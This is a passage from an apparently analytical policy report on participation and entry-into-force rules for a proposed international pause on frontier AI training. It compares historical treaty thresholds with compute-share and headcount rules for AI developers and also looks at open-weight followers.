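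Supporters of the ban hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, even in states that have not joined. An AI pause that began without the leading developers would have much less time for such pressure to work, because those developers would still be training their next models.

### Naming the states that must join

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, can enter into force only after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. It opened for signature in September 1996 and, thirty years later, is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, bringing the number of missing ratifications to nine.

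The drafters listed the states that had joined in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty, and that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of states with power or research reactors. Reactors were a rough sign of who might be able to build a bomb. This rule put Bangladesh and Peru on the list, each with the same veto as the United States. The list has not changed since 1996, so it does not include the United Arab Emirates, which started its first power reactor in 2020. A roster of AI developers based on a compute threshold would have both problems if nobody could update it.

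India objected during the negotiations to being on the list, which it regarded as pressure to join a treaty it opposed. It blocked agreement in the conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. Several nuclear powers had insisted on a rule that could not be met without India, and they got it. India's refusal alone has since been enough to keep the treaty from taking effect.

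The other hold-outs have also had reasons to wait for one another. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China has not ratified ahead of the United States. Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the American position. The treaty's procedure for delay lets the states that have ratified hold conferences to encourage the rest, but those conferences cannot remove a state from the list.

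The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also required ratification by named states. It needed the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus any 40 others. The three named states had sponsored the treaty and wanted it to succeed, and it entered into force in March 1970, only 20 months after it opened for signature. France and China, the other two nuclear powers of the time, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had named them too, it might have entered into force 22 years later than it did.

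The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only willing states among those that had to ratify it before it took effect, while the test-ban treaty also named unwilling ones. A pause agreement that named the United States and China could take effect quickly if the two had negotiated it together. If negotiators named either country to pressure it into joining, the test-ban treaty's history suggests that it could hold out for decades.

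### Two-thirds of the world's CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. By that date, 29 states and the European Economic Community had joined, with roughly 82 per cent of world consumption, so both conditions were met.

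The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which counts a chemical toward the country that uses it instead of the one that makes it. The drafters set 1986 as the reference year but attached no table of national shares. States did not have to report their 1986 figures until three months after joining, and could submit their best estimates if they had no data. These gaps did little harm because the final total was well above two-thirds. If it had been 67 per cent, states could have argued about whether the protocol was in force.

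The larger developing countries stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other members had agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. The two-thirds rule had let the protocol begin without them, and the protocol's limits on trade with non-members gave outsiders another reason to join. An AI pause might not be able to start without China, which already has some of the leading AI developers. China consumed few CFCs in 1987, so the protocol's other members could wait several years for it to join.

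### How the American refusal gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, from December 1997 to February 2005. The clause reproduced in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* required at least 55 parties to the UN's climate convention to ratify. They had to include enough of the industrialised states in the convention's Annex I to account for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

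Negotiators settled the base for calculating shares in advance with a table. The UNFCCC, the climate convention's secretariat, compiled it from the reports that 34 industrialised states had submitted by the day the protocol was adopted. The table excluded emissions from land use and forestry because states had measured them in different ways. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the total, Russia 17.4 and Japan 8.5. Ukraine belonged to the industrialised group but was not in the table, so its ratification in 2004 raised the number of parties but did not increase the share of emissions.

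The Kyoto Protocol met its requirement of 55 parties well before its requirement that they account for 55 per cent of emissions. Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002, but only Iceland, the Czech Republic and Romania were in the emissions table, and together they accounted for 2.5 per cent of the emissions counted towards the threshold. The 15 members of the European Union, Japan, Norway and Slovakia ratified over the next 12 days and brought the share to 36 per cent. It reached 44 per cent by July 2003 and stayed there for 16 months.

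When the negotiators wrote the rule, no single state had a veto, because the threshold was 55 per cent and no state held more than 45 per cent. That changed in 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The remaining states held 63.9 per cent, so the threshold could be met only if states with no more than another 8.9 points stayed out. Russia, with 17.4 per cent, now had a veto, while Japan's 8.5 per cent fell just short of one.

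The formula for a veto therefore needs another term. If parties with a combined share r have already refused, a remaining party with share s can block the agreement when

s > 1 − q − r

Here q is 55 per cent and r is 36.1 per cent, which gives 8.9 per cent. Australia, with another 2.1 per cent, also stayed out until December 2007. Each refusal made the remaining signatures more valuable, and Australia's lowered the figure to 6.8 per cent, which gave Japan a veto, and Germany one on paper.

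Russia used its position more than once. At the November 2001 climate talks in Marrakech, it threatened to block agreement over its credit for carbon absorbed by its forests, according to edie's *Russia stalls final outcome of international climate talks*. Governments had already agreed on Russia's allowance in July. One draft decision, in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), capped the credit at 25 megatons of carbon a year, while another UNFCCC draft set it at 33 megatons, the figure governments adopted. The difference came to 40 megatons over the protocol's first five-year period. *Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord; Pact Ready for Ratification by Governments* (2001) reports that late concessions to Russia and Japan closed the talks.

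Three years later the bargaining had moved to trade. The European Union hinted that it would support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization and allow Russians to travel without visas, according to Physics Today's *Russia to ratify climate protocol*. In May 2004 the EU signed a deal backing Russian membership. President Vladimir Putin told reporters that the deal could only help Russia's position on Kyoto and that he would speed up ratification, according to DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO* (2004). Russia ratified that November. It said in its ratification statement, published by WIPO, that "the Protocol can enter into force only if the Russian Federation ratifies it."

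Some of these offers might have come without the veto. *The Kyoto Protocol*, which combines statistical analysis with case studies of Russia and Poland, found that European countries offered incentives, such as EU membership, to most of the participants. The EU was therefore willing to offer them even to countries whose signatures were not decisive. But Russia could reopen a settled question at Marrakech mainly because the others could not go ahead without it.

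When Russia ratified, the share rose to nearly 62 per cent, and the protocol became binding on 128 parties, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The United States never ratified. Developing countries could count towards the 55 parties but not towards the share, and they had no targets to meet, so China's ratification did nothing to limit its emissions.

The same arithmetic could apply to the five American labs. Under a threshold of 60 per cent of their combined compute, no lab would start with a veto. If OpenAI refused to sign, the others would have 71.6 per cent between them and could lose only another 11.6 points before falling below the threshold, so Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta would each have a veto.

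### Paris and the frozen table of emissions

The Paris Agreement kept Kyoto's two numbers but changed the emissions total used for the percentage. Article 21 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* required 55 parties accounting for 55 per cent of the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. It defined those emissions as the latest amounts the parties had reported by the day of adoption, 12 December 2015. Governments told the secretariat to publish the figures that day and to use them only for this clause.

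The resulting UNFCCC table is a poor description of the world's emissions, and according to its own footnote, the total is not an accurate global estimate. China's share of 20.09 per cent came from a figure that was ten years old, and the American share of 17.89 per cent came from 2013 data. India's figure was from 2000 and Guatemala's from 1990. Sierra Leone's reported emissions gave it 0.98 per cent, more than Spain or Saudi Arabia. Five states, including Somalia and Libya, had no figure and so counted only toward the number of parties.

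Yeo (2016), in *Paris Agreement on climate change to 'enter into force'*, compares the table with estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a research network, which put China at 27 per cent of world emissions in 2014 and the United States at 15 per cent. Together that is about 42 per cent, against the 38 per cent that counted. The table's older data explain only part of the gap, because the Global Carbon Project's figures cover only carbon dioxide, while the table also includes other greenhouse gases.

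Governments could tolerate these errors because no party was near the 45 per cent that would have given it a veto. *After COP21*, an analysis by the World Resources Institute, a think tank, calculated that the threshold could not be met without at least one of China, the United States, the European Union and Russia. The table supports a stricter conclusion, that the agreement needed China or the United States, or else both the EU and Russia. The rest of the world had 42.4 per cent. Adding Russia alone would bring that to 49.9 per cent, and adding the EU alone would bring it to 54.5, just short of the required 55.

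Because the shares were known in advance, everyone could see what was missing. On 22 April 2016, the first day states could join, 15 did so, most of them small island states. WRI's *Getting Over the Finish Line* added the states that had promised to join early, including China and the United States, and reached 49.3 per cent. It listed several ways to close the gap: Russia alone, any two of Brazil, India and Japan, or Japan with South Africa and South Korea. No single state was therefore essential, as Russia had been under Kyoto.

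China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016. By 21 September it had 60 parties accounting for 47.76 per cent of global emissions, according to IISD's *31 Countries Join Paris Agreement at UN High-Level Event, Passing First Threshold* (2016). That was enough members for the agreement to take effect, but too small a share of emissions. India joined on 2 October. Russia said it would not hurry, and the others went ahead without it. On 5 October the EU and seven of its members, along with Bolivia, Canada and Nepal, raised the share above the threshold.

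News reports from that day give two different totals. DW's *UN* (2016) gives 72 countries and 56.75 per cent, while Harvey (2016), in *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*, gives 74 parties and 58.82 per cent. The difference of two parties and 2.07 points exactly matches Bolivia and Canada's combined share in the table, so DW's figure was probably the count before those two joined. Either total was enough for the agreement to enter into force. On the larger total, it would still have done so if any one of that day's new parties had stayed out, even Germany, which had the largest share among them at 2.56 per cent.

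The EU's own ratification added nothing to the share, because under Article 21 an organisation's ratification does not count on top of its members'. Only the emissions of the seven members that had deposited their own documents counted, and these made up 4.57 percentage points of the EU's 12.08. A pause agreement would need a similar provision if a parent company and its subsidiary, or a cloud provider and its tenant, could both sign for the same chips.

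The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after adoption. This speed was a problem because only parties could vote at the agreement's first meeting. A legal note, UNFCCC's *Entry into force of the Paris Agreement*, had warned that a small group might make important decisions about how the agreement would work without the other states having a vote. The note suggested opening the meeting and then suspending it until more states had joined. A pause that began with a bare majority of compute could face the same complaint from developers who joined a few months later, after the inspection rules had been written.

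The Paris Agreement's threshold also applied only to its entry into force. The United States left, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and the agreement continued each time. The other parties' share of emissions in the frozen table would still have been far above 55 per cent, but the agreement would have continued even if their share had fallen below that. A pause with a similar clause would also stay in force after a large developer left.

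Freezing the emissions table was reasonable because emissions change slowly. After roughly a decade, China's counted share was about seven percentage points too low. A frozen compute table would go out of date much faster, since the Colossus 1 contract alone could shift four or five points among the five American labs.

### Counting ships by their flag

Shipping conventions give each state a share based on the gross tonnage of its merchant fleet, which reflects the ships' internal volume. A ship counts towards the state whose flag it flies, and owners can choose the flag. Many choose Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, whose registries together hold around 40 per cent of the world's tonnage. The Marshall Islands has some 40,000 people, but its ratification counts for more than that of Greece, whose companies own one of the world's largest fleets.

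The count reflects a real power of flag states, which inspect and certify the ships on their registers. But the companies that pay for new equipment are often in other countries. An AI agreement that counted chips by the country where their owner is registered would similarly separate legal control from practical control, and companies might find it easier to move a subsidiary than a data centre.

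The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species through the water they carry for stability. Governments adopted it in February 2004. It would take effect 12 months after at least 30 states, together holding 35 per cent of world shipping tonnage, had joined. Enough states had joined years before their combined fleets reached the required tonnage.

Officials compared the members' current fleets with the current world fleet, whereas Kyoto and Paris used fixed emissions figures. Both fleet totals changed as owners built, scrapped and re-registered ships. Suppose members have 350 million of the world's 1,000 million gross tons, exactly 35 per cent. If the world fleet grows by 50 million and all the new ships fly other flags, the members' share falls to 33.3 per cent although no member has left. After several new ratifications in the winter of 2015–16,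 the International Maritime Organization had to check its figures to see whether the threshold had been met, and found that the total was less than one percentage point short.

Finland's accession in September 2016 took the total to 35.14 per cent, with 52 states. Finland's fleet is small, but it was enough to close the remaining gap. Panama, then the world's largest registry, joined the next month, and the total jumped to more than 53 per cent. The convention entered into force in September 2017, over 13 years after its adoption. In the later years, Panama or any of several medium-sized registries could have brought the convention into force by joining, so none of them held a veto as Russia had.

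The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, adopted in May 2009, set three conditions for entry into force. It required 15 member states, with 40 per cent of world tonnage between them and a recycling volume equal to at least 3 per cent of their combined fleet. Recycling volume was the sum of each state's highest annual total in the past ten years. The third condition was included because, without the main recycling countries, the convention would have covered few of the yards it was meant to regulate.

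That third condition measured recycling capacity against the members' own fleet, so a large registry could move the convention further from taking effect by ratifying it. Suppose members have a fleet of 100 million gross tons and yards that can recycle 3.5 million, or 3.5 per cent. If a registry with 30 million gross tons and no yards joins, the figure falls to 2.7 per cent, and the condition is no longer met. In every other treaty here, an additional member could only help.

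Negotiators therefore needed registries and recycling states to join at about the same time. On 26 June 2023, Liberia supplied the missing tonnage and Bangladesh, one of the main shipbreaking countries, supplied the missing recycling volume. The convention entered into force two years later, 16 years after its adoption. An AI agreement that required its members to control chip supply equal to some percentage of their own compute would have the same defect, which measuring supply against a fixed world total would avoid.

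### How much eight treaties can show

The table measures the wait from adoption, or from opening for signature in the case of the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties.

| Treaty | Condition | Wait | Who proved decisive | Who was outside at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | 50 states | 3.5 years | No single state | All nuclear-armed states |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 listed states | Not in force after 30 years | Each of the nine missing states | Not applicable |
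| Non-proliferation | 3 named states and 40 others | 1.7 years | The three sponsors | France and China |
| Montreal | 11 parties and two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1.3 years | The largest users of CFCs | China and India |
| Kyoto | 55 parties and 55% of industrialised states' 1990 emissions | 7.2 years | Russia | The United States and Australia |
| Paris | 55 parties and 55% of reported world emissions | 0.9 years | China and the United States, then the EU's members | Russia |
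| Ballast water | 30 states and 35% of tonnage | 13.6 years | Finland, by a narrow margin | China and the United States |
| Hong Kong | 15 states, 40% of tonnage and a recycling volume | 16.1 years | Liberia and Bangladesh | China |

Kyoto, Paris and both shipping conventions reached the required number of members before the required share, partly because many small states can join with little burden, as the islands did under Paris. In such cases, the membership requirement ensured wide support, but the share requirement determined when the treaty took effect.

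The difference in waiting times is weaker evidence about the rules than it seems. Paris and Kyoto had the same two numbers, and Kyoto took more than eight times as long to reach them. But Kyoto set binding targets for industrialised states, while Paris let each government write its own pledge, which made joining much less demanding. Governments were also in a hurry in 2016. Donald Trump had promised to take the United States out of the Paris Agreement if he won that November's election, and Article 28 of the agreement stopped any party from giving notice to leave until three years after it took effect for that party.

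Drafters also choose a rule with particular states in mind. Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban expected the nuclear powers to refuse, so they wrote a rule that didn't need them. The sponsors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty named themselves as required ratifiers. If easy treaties tend to get one kind of rule and difficult treaties another, differences in how long they took to enter into force reflect the difficulty as well as the rule. Eight cases are too few to separate the two effects, and they are not a random sample of treaties.

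A treaty can also enter into force without working. The nuclear weapons ban is in force but has not removed any warheads, and world emissions kept rising after Kyoto took effect. The test-ban treaty is not in force, yet its monitoring network already operates, and North Korea was the only state to carry out declared nuclear tests in the 25 years after 1998. The Montreal Protocol largely eliminated the chemicals it covered, helped by later amendments, affordable substitutes and its trade rules.

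The mechanisms are better evidence than the dates. Once the United States refused to join, the emissions table gave Russia a veto, regardless of the politics. Similarly, a share calculated from current data falls when non-members grow faster than members. Before anyone signs, drafters of a pause agreement could work out who would gain a veto after each likely refusal and how far the shares would move in a year.

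## How does each rule treat developers of open-weight models?

Several companies that publish their models' weights have come within months of the frontier using a small fraction of the leaders' compute. Such a company can count as much as OpenAI under a headcount rule, but it counts for very little under a compute-share rule. The Montreal Protocol could weigh countries by CFC consumption because a country that consumed few CFCs did little harm to the ozone layer, but compute is a poorer guide to which AI developers matter.

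### Publishers, followers and modifiers

Some of the companies that publish weights are among those with the most compute. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google DeepMind publishes the Gemma models, and Meta and Nvidia have published models too. Publishing weights does not change how a participation rule counts these companies. OpenAI, for example, has 28.4 per cent of the five labs' compute either way.

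Companies also change their minds about whether to publish their model weights. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta seemed to be backing away from them, though it planned to offer open versions of its next models eventually. Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek published its R1 model. An agreement with a separate category for open-weight developers would have to keep reclassifying companies.

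The followers have much less compute but stay fairly close to the leaders. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, which makes the GLM models), the phone maker Xiaomi and the French company Mistral AI. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Zhipu AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined.

People who download published weights and modify them, for example by training a model further or removing its safeguards, have no organisation that could sign for them. A count of developers leaves them out, their compute is a tiny part of any total used to calculate shares, and nobody could list them by name. An agreement between states could cover them, because a government can pass laws that apply to everyone in its territory.

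The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

### How far behind the open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about four to eight months. Each is the number of months between the release of an open model and the release of a closed model that performed about as well.

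| Who measured it | Date (2026) | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | The best open-weight models since January, on general capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five subject areas | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Open-weight models, on assembling furniture from photos | About 7 months |
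| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, on cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the average gap since January was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that they had to attack on their own. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests.

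How far a model appears to trail can depend on which tests are used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, but by about eight months on CAISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. A developer can't train its model on questions it hasn't seen, so the eight-month figure is probably closer to the truth for the skills those tests cover.

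Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the same split. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind on cyberattacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

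It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests through most of 2025, and open models have since gained ground on those tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general capability of about three months in October 2025, and that lag had grown slightly by the following May.

### Similar scores on much less compute

Epoch AI's table of models lists training compute beside capability. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are marked as speculative.

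| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

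Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. That comparison is too favorable to Moonshot, because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and Moonshot had six more months of published research to draw on. GPT-5, a fairer comparison, used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly higher, five months earlier.

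The compute gap remains large for newer models. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives V4 Pro 49 billion active parameters, those used to process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one fiftieth of Grok 4's total. In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, although leading developers rarely publish these figures and may have run larger ones.

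All the open models in the table exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A pause with that limit would have to stop these developers' next models as well as the leaders'.

### A sixth developer with 300,000 H100e

Suppose a developer called Elm, with 300,000 H100e, joins the five American labs on the roster. The total rises from 6.13 million to 6.43 million H100e, and Elm has 4.7 per cent of it.

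| Rule for the six | Can a pause start without Elm? | Can Elm block it alone? | Elm's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five developers | yes | no | 17% |
| 80 per cent of compute | yes | no | 8% |
| All six developers | no | yes | 17% |
| The five original labs, named | yes | no | 0% |

Under the 80 per cent rule, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta could start a pause with their 85.8 per cent of the compute while Elm kept training. Elm's signature would matter only if Anthropic or Meta refused. Without Meta, for example, the other four labs would have 79.8 per cent and would need Elm to reach 80. Elm alone could block a pause only if the required share were above 95.3 per cent.

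Having several developers of Elm's size would make little difference. Five of them would together have 19.7 per cent of the compute, and the American labs could still reach the 80 per cent needed to start a pause without them.

Under a headcount rule, adding Elm to the roster could let a pause start with a smaller share of the compute. If the rule still required any four developers, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Elm could start one with 48.2 per cent, without OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before Elm joined, any four developers held at least 71.6 per cent. Drafters would need to raise the required number of signatories whenever they lengthened the roster.

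Elm's small share is a poor guide to what it could train. If each of its chips ran at 10¹⁵ operations a second, Elm could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 19 days, or in about two months at a third of that speed. It could match Kimi K2.5's in under six hours. A developer also needs compute for experiments before a final run, and Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on the final run. Still, a share rule set at 80 per cent would let a pause begin while a developer that could train a frontier-scale model remained free to continue.

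The main objection to a share rule is that the leaders would be pausing partly for fear of rivals catching up, yet the rivals most likely to catch up may have too little compute to count. Those rivals could also win customers, because if the leaders' models stopped improving, more of their customers would find a cheaper model good enough. A long run on UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far than the others.

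### Would the followers slow down too?

Defenders of a share rule can reply that followers depend on leaders, because followers need chips that the leaders' countries control and learn from the leaders' models and ideas. If so, a pause among companies with most of the compute would slow the followers down too, and their signatures would matter less.

Moonshot's disclosures suggest that it used export versions of Nvidia chips and chips from another, unnamed supplier for Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. Cutting off chip supply would limit how fast a follower could grow, but would not take away the chips it already had. It would also need governments to act, so a pause agreed only between developers could not rely on it.

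Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the best-documented way that trailing developers learn from leading ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute.

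One test of distillation's limits used DeepSeek-R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On a set of hard mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters, nearly as many as R1, scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distillation may also teach some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so a rival would struggle to collect the outputs it needed.

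Distillation could continue during a pause, because leaders that stopped training could still sell access to their existing models, and followers could keep learning from them. Distillation also needs little data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. Distillation could therefore keep helping followers until they had nearly caught up with the leaders' last models, when they would have no stronger model to copy.

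Followers also make progress of their own:

- DeepSeek trains more than ten specialised models in-house and then distils from those, The Decoder reports. DeepSeek's paper does not confirm the suspicion that it also distils from GPT or Claude.
- Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as Kimi K2. This is the company's own figure.
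- Z.ai says that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Leaders still produced many of the biggest ideas. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern Transformer-based language models and with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes using several times less compute. If leaders stopped publishing research and releasing models, followers would lose this way of catching up quickly.

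Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully keep up, but it was considering a race in which the leaders keep advancing. If the leaders stop, a follower that keeps improving at any pace will eventually catch up. The time this takes is the follower's current lag divided by the fraction of its previous pace that it maintains.

| Follower's pace after the leaders stop | Starting 4 months behind | Starting 8 months behind |
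|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 32 months |

The reply is therefore a better reason to leave followers out of a short pause than out of a long one. If followers started eight months behind and slowed to half their old pace, the leaders could stop for six months without much risk. For every row of the table, a pause of several years would need the followers to join or governments to stop them.

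### Signing does not recall published weights

A company that joins a pause can stop training, but it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous only if it has kept the weights private. UK AISI points out that once the weights are released, the developer permanently loses control over access, and anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

An October 2026 Epoch AI report found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. If Z.ai signed a pause agreement, existing copies of the model could still do this.

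People could also improve those copies. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep using models that existed before the agreement and post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. That is lower than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for training a new model, but a small group could still reach it. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 72 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters that small. It calculates that reaching 10²⁴ FLOP on such a cluster would take two years, which somebody might notice.

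Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 shows that post-training alone can improve a model considerably. A few people with 16 chips would achieve less than Z.ai, which has its own researchers and far more chips, but each new open-weight release before a pause gives such a group a better starting point. A follower's signature is therefore worth more if it comes early enough to keep the follower's next model from being published.

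UK AISI notes that open weights also let users keep their data private and let outside researchers do some kinds of safety work. To help preserve these benefits, a pause agreement could let members keep sharing older models and stop only the publication of more capable ones.

### Weighting members by capability

One remedy is to base each member's weight partly on how capable its models are, so that followers count for more than they would by compute alone. Drafters would need a single capability score for each developer.

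CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how to produce one. It borrows a method from educational testing in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving five subject areas equal weight. It then put the capabilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800.

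Those scores are hard to turn into shares. Predictions depend only on the difference between θ and δ, so CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model and task without changing any prediction, but this would change the shares. Drafters could avoid the problem by using the odds of solving a task as the weight, but that gives a very different answer.

| Model | Share using the scores | Share after adding 1,000 to each | Share using the odds |
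|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 37% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26% | 30% | 6% |

The same test results could give DeepSeek a weight of 6 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on the method. Negotiators would know which method suited them before they chose one. With compute, they can at least agree that a developer with twice as many chips has twice as much compute.

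Suppose they treated all six developers as equally capable, the most generous assumption for Elm, and gave compute and capability equal weight. Elm's share would rise from 4.7 to 10.7 per cent. The other five would still have 89.3 per cent, so a pause could still start without Elm under an 80 per cent rule.

Capability scores also come too late, since they describe each developer's last model and a pause concerns the next one. MIRI prefers limits on compute because a developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but can learn what the model can do only afterwards. Developers could also influence their scores by training for the tests to gain weight or holding back their best model to lose it.

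A separate condition would deal with followers more directly by letting the pause begin only if no developer outside it had a model within, say, six months of the best. Whether a developer fell within that limit could depend on the tests used, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro either two or eight months behind. The condition would also give every follower inside the limit a veto. If all five American labs and the five followers named above had to join, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of signing, the pause would have an 11 per cent chance of starting, compared with 33 per cent if only the American labs had to join.

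An agreement between states would need fewer signatures to cover the same companies. China's signature would bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi, and France's would bind Mistral. But under a share rule, states could meet most thresholds without China or France, so drafters who wanted to be sure of covering the followers would have to name both as required signatories, and either government could then block the pause.

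## How does each rule treat small states and new entrants?

Most states have no frontier developer and few AI chips, so they would have little to stop under a pause. Some of the companies that will train frontier models in a few years do not exist yet. How an agreement counts its members determines whether small states and future companies have any say in it.

### Equal votes and weighted votes

The United Nations Charter treats its members as sovereign equals, so Tuvalu and China each have one vote in the General Assembly. A headcount of states applies the same principle to a pause, with each ratification counting equally towards the number needed for it to take effect. A share rule is more like the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a member's votes depend mainly on how much money it pays in. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the IMF's votes, and the most important decisions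 need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. The IMF also gives every member the same number of basic votes, but these make up only about 5.5 per cent of the total, or 0.03 per cent for each of its 191 members. That share of the world's AI chips would be about 6,000 H100 equivalents, and many states probably have far fewer.

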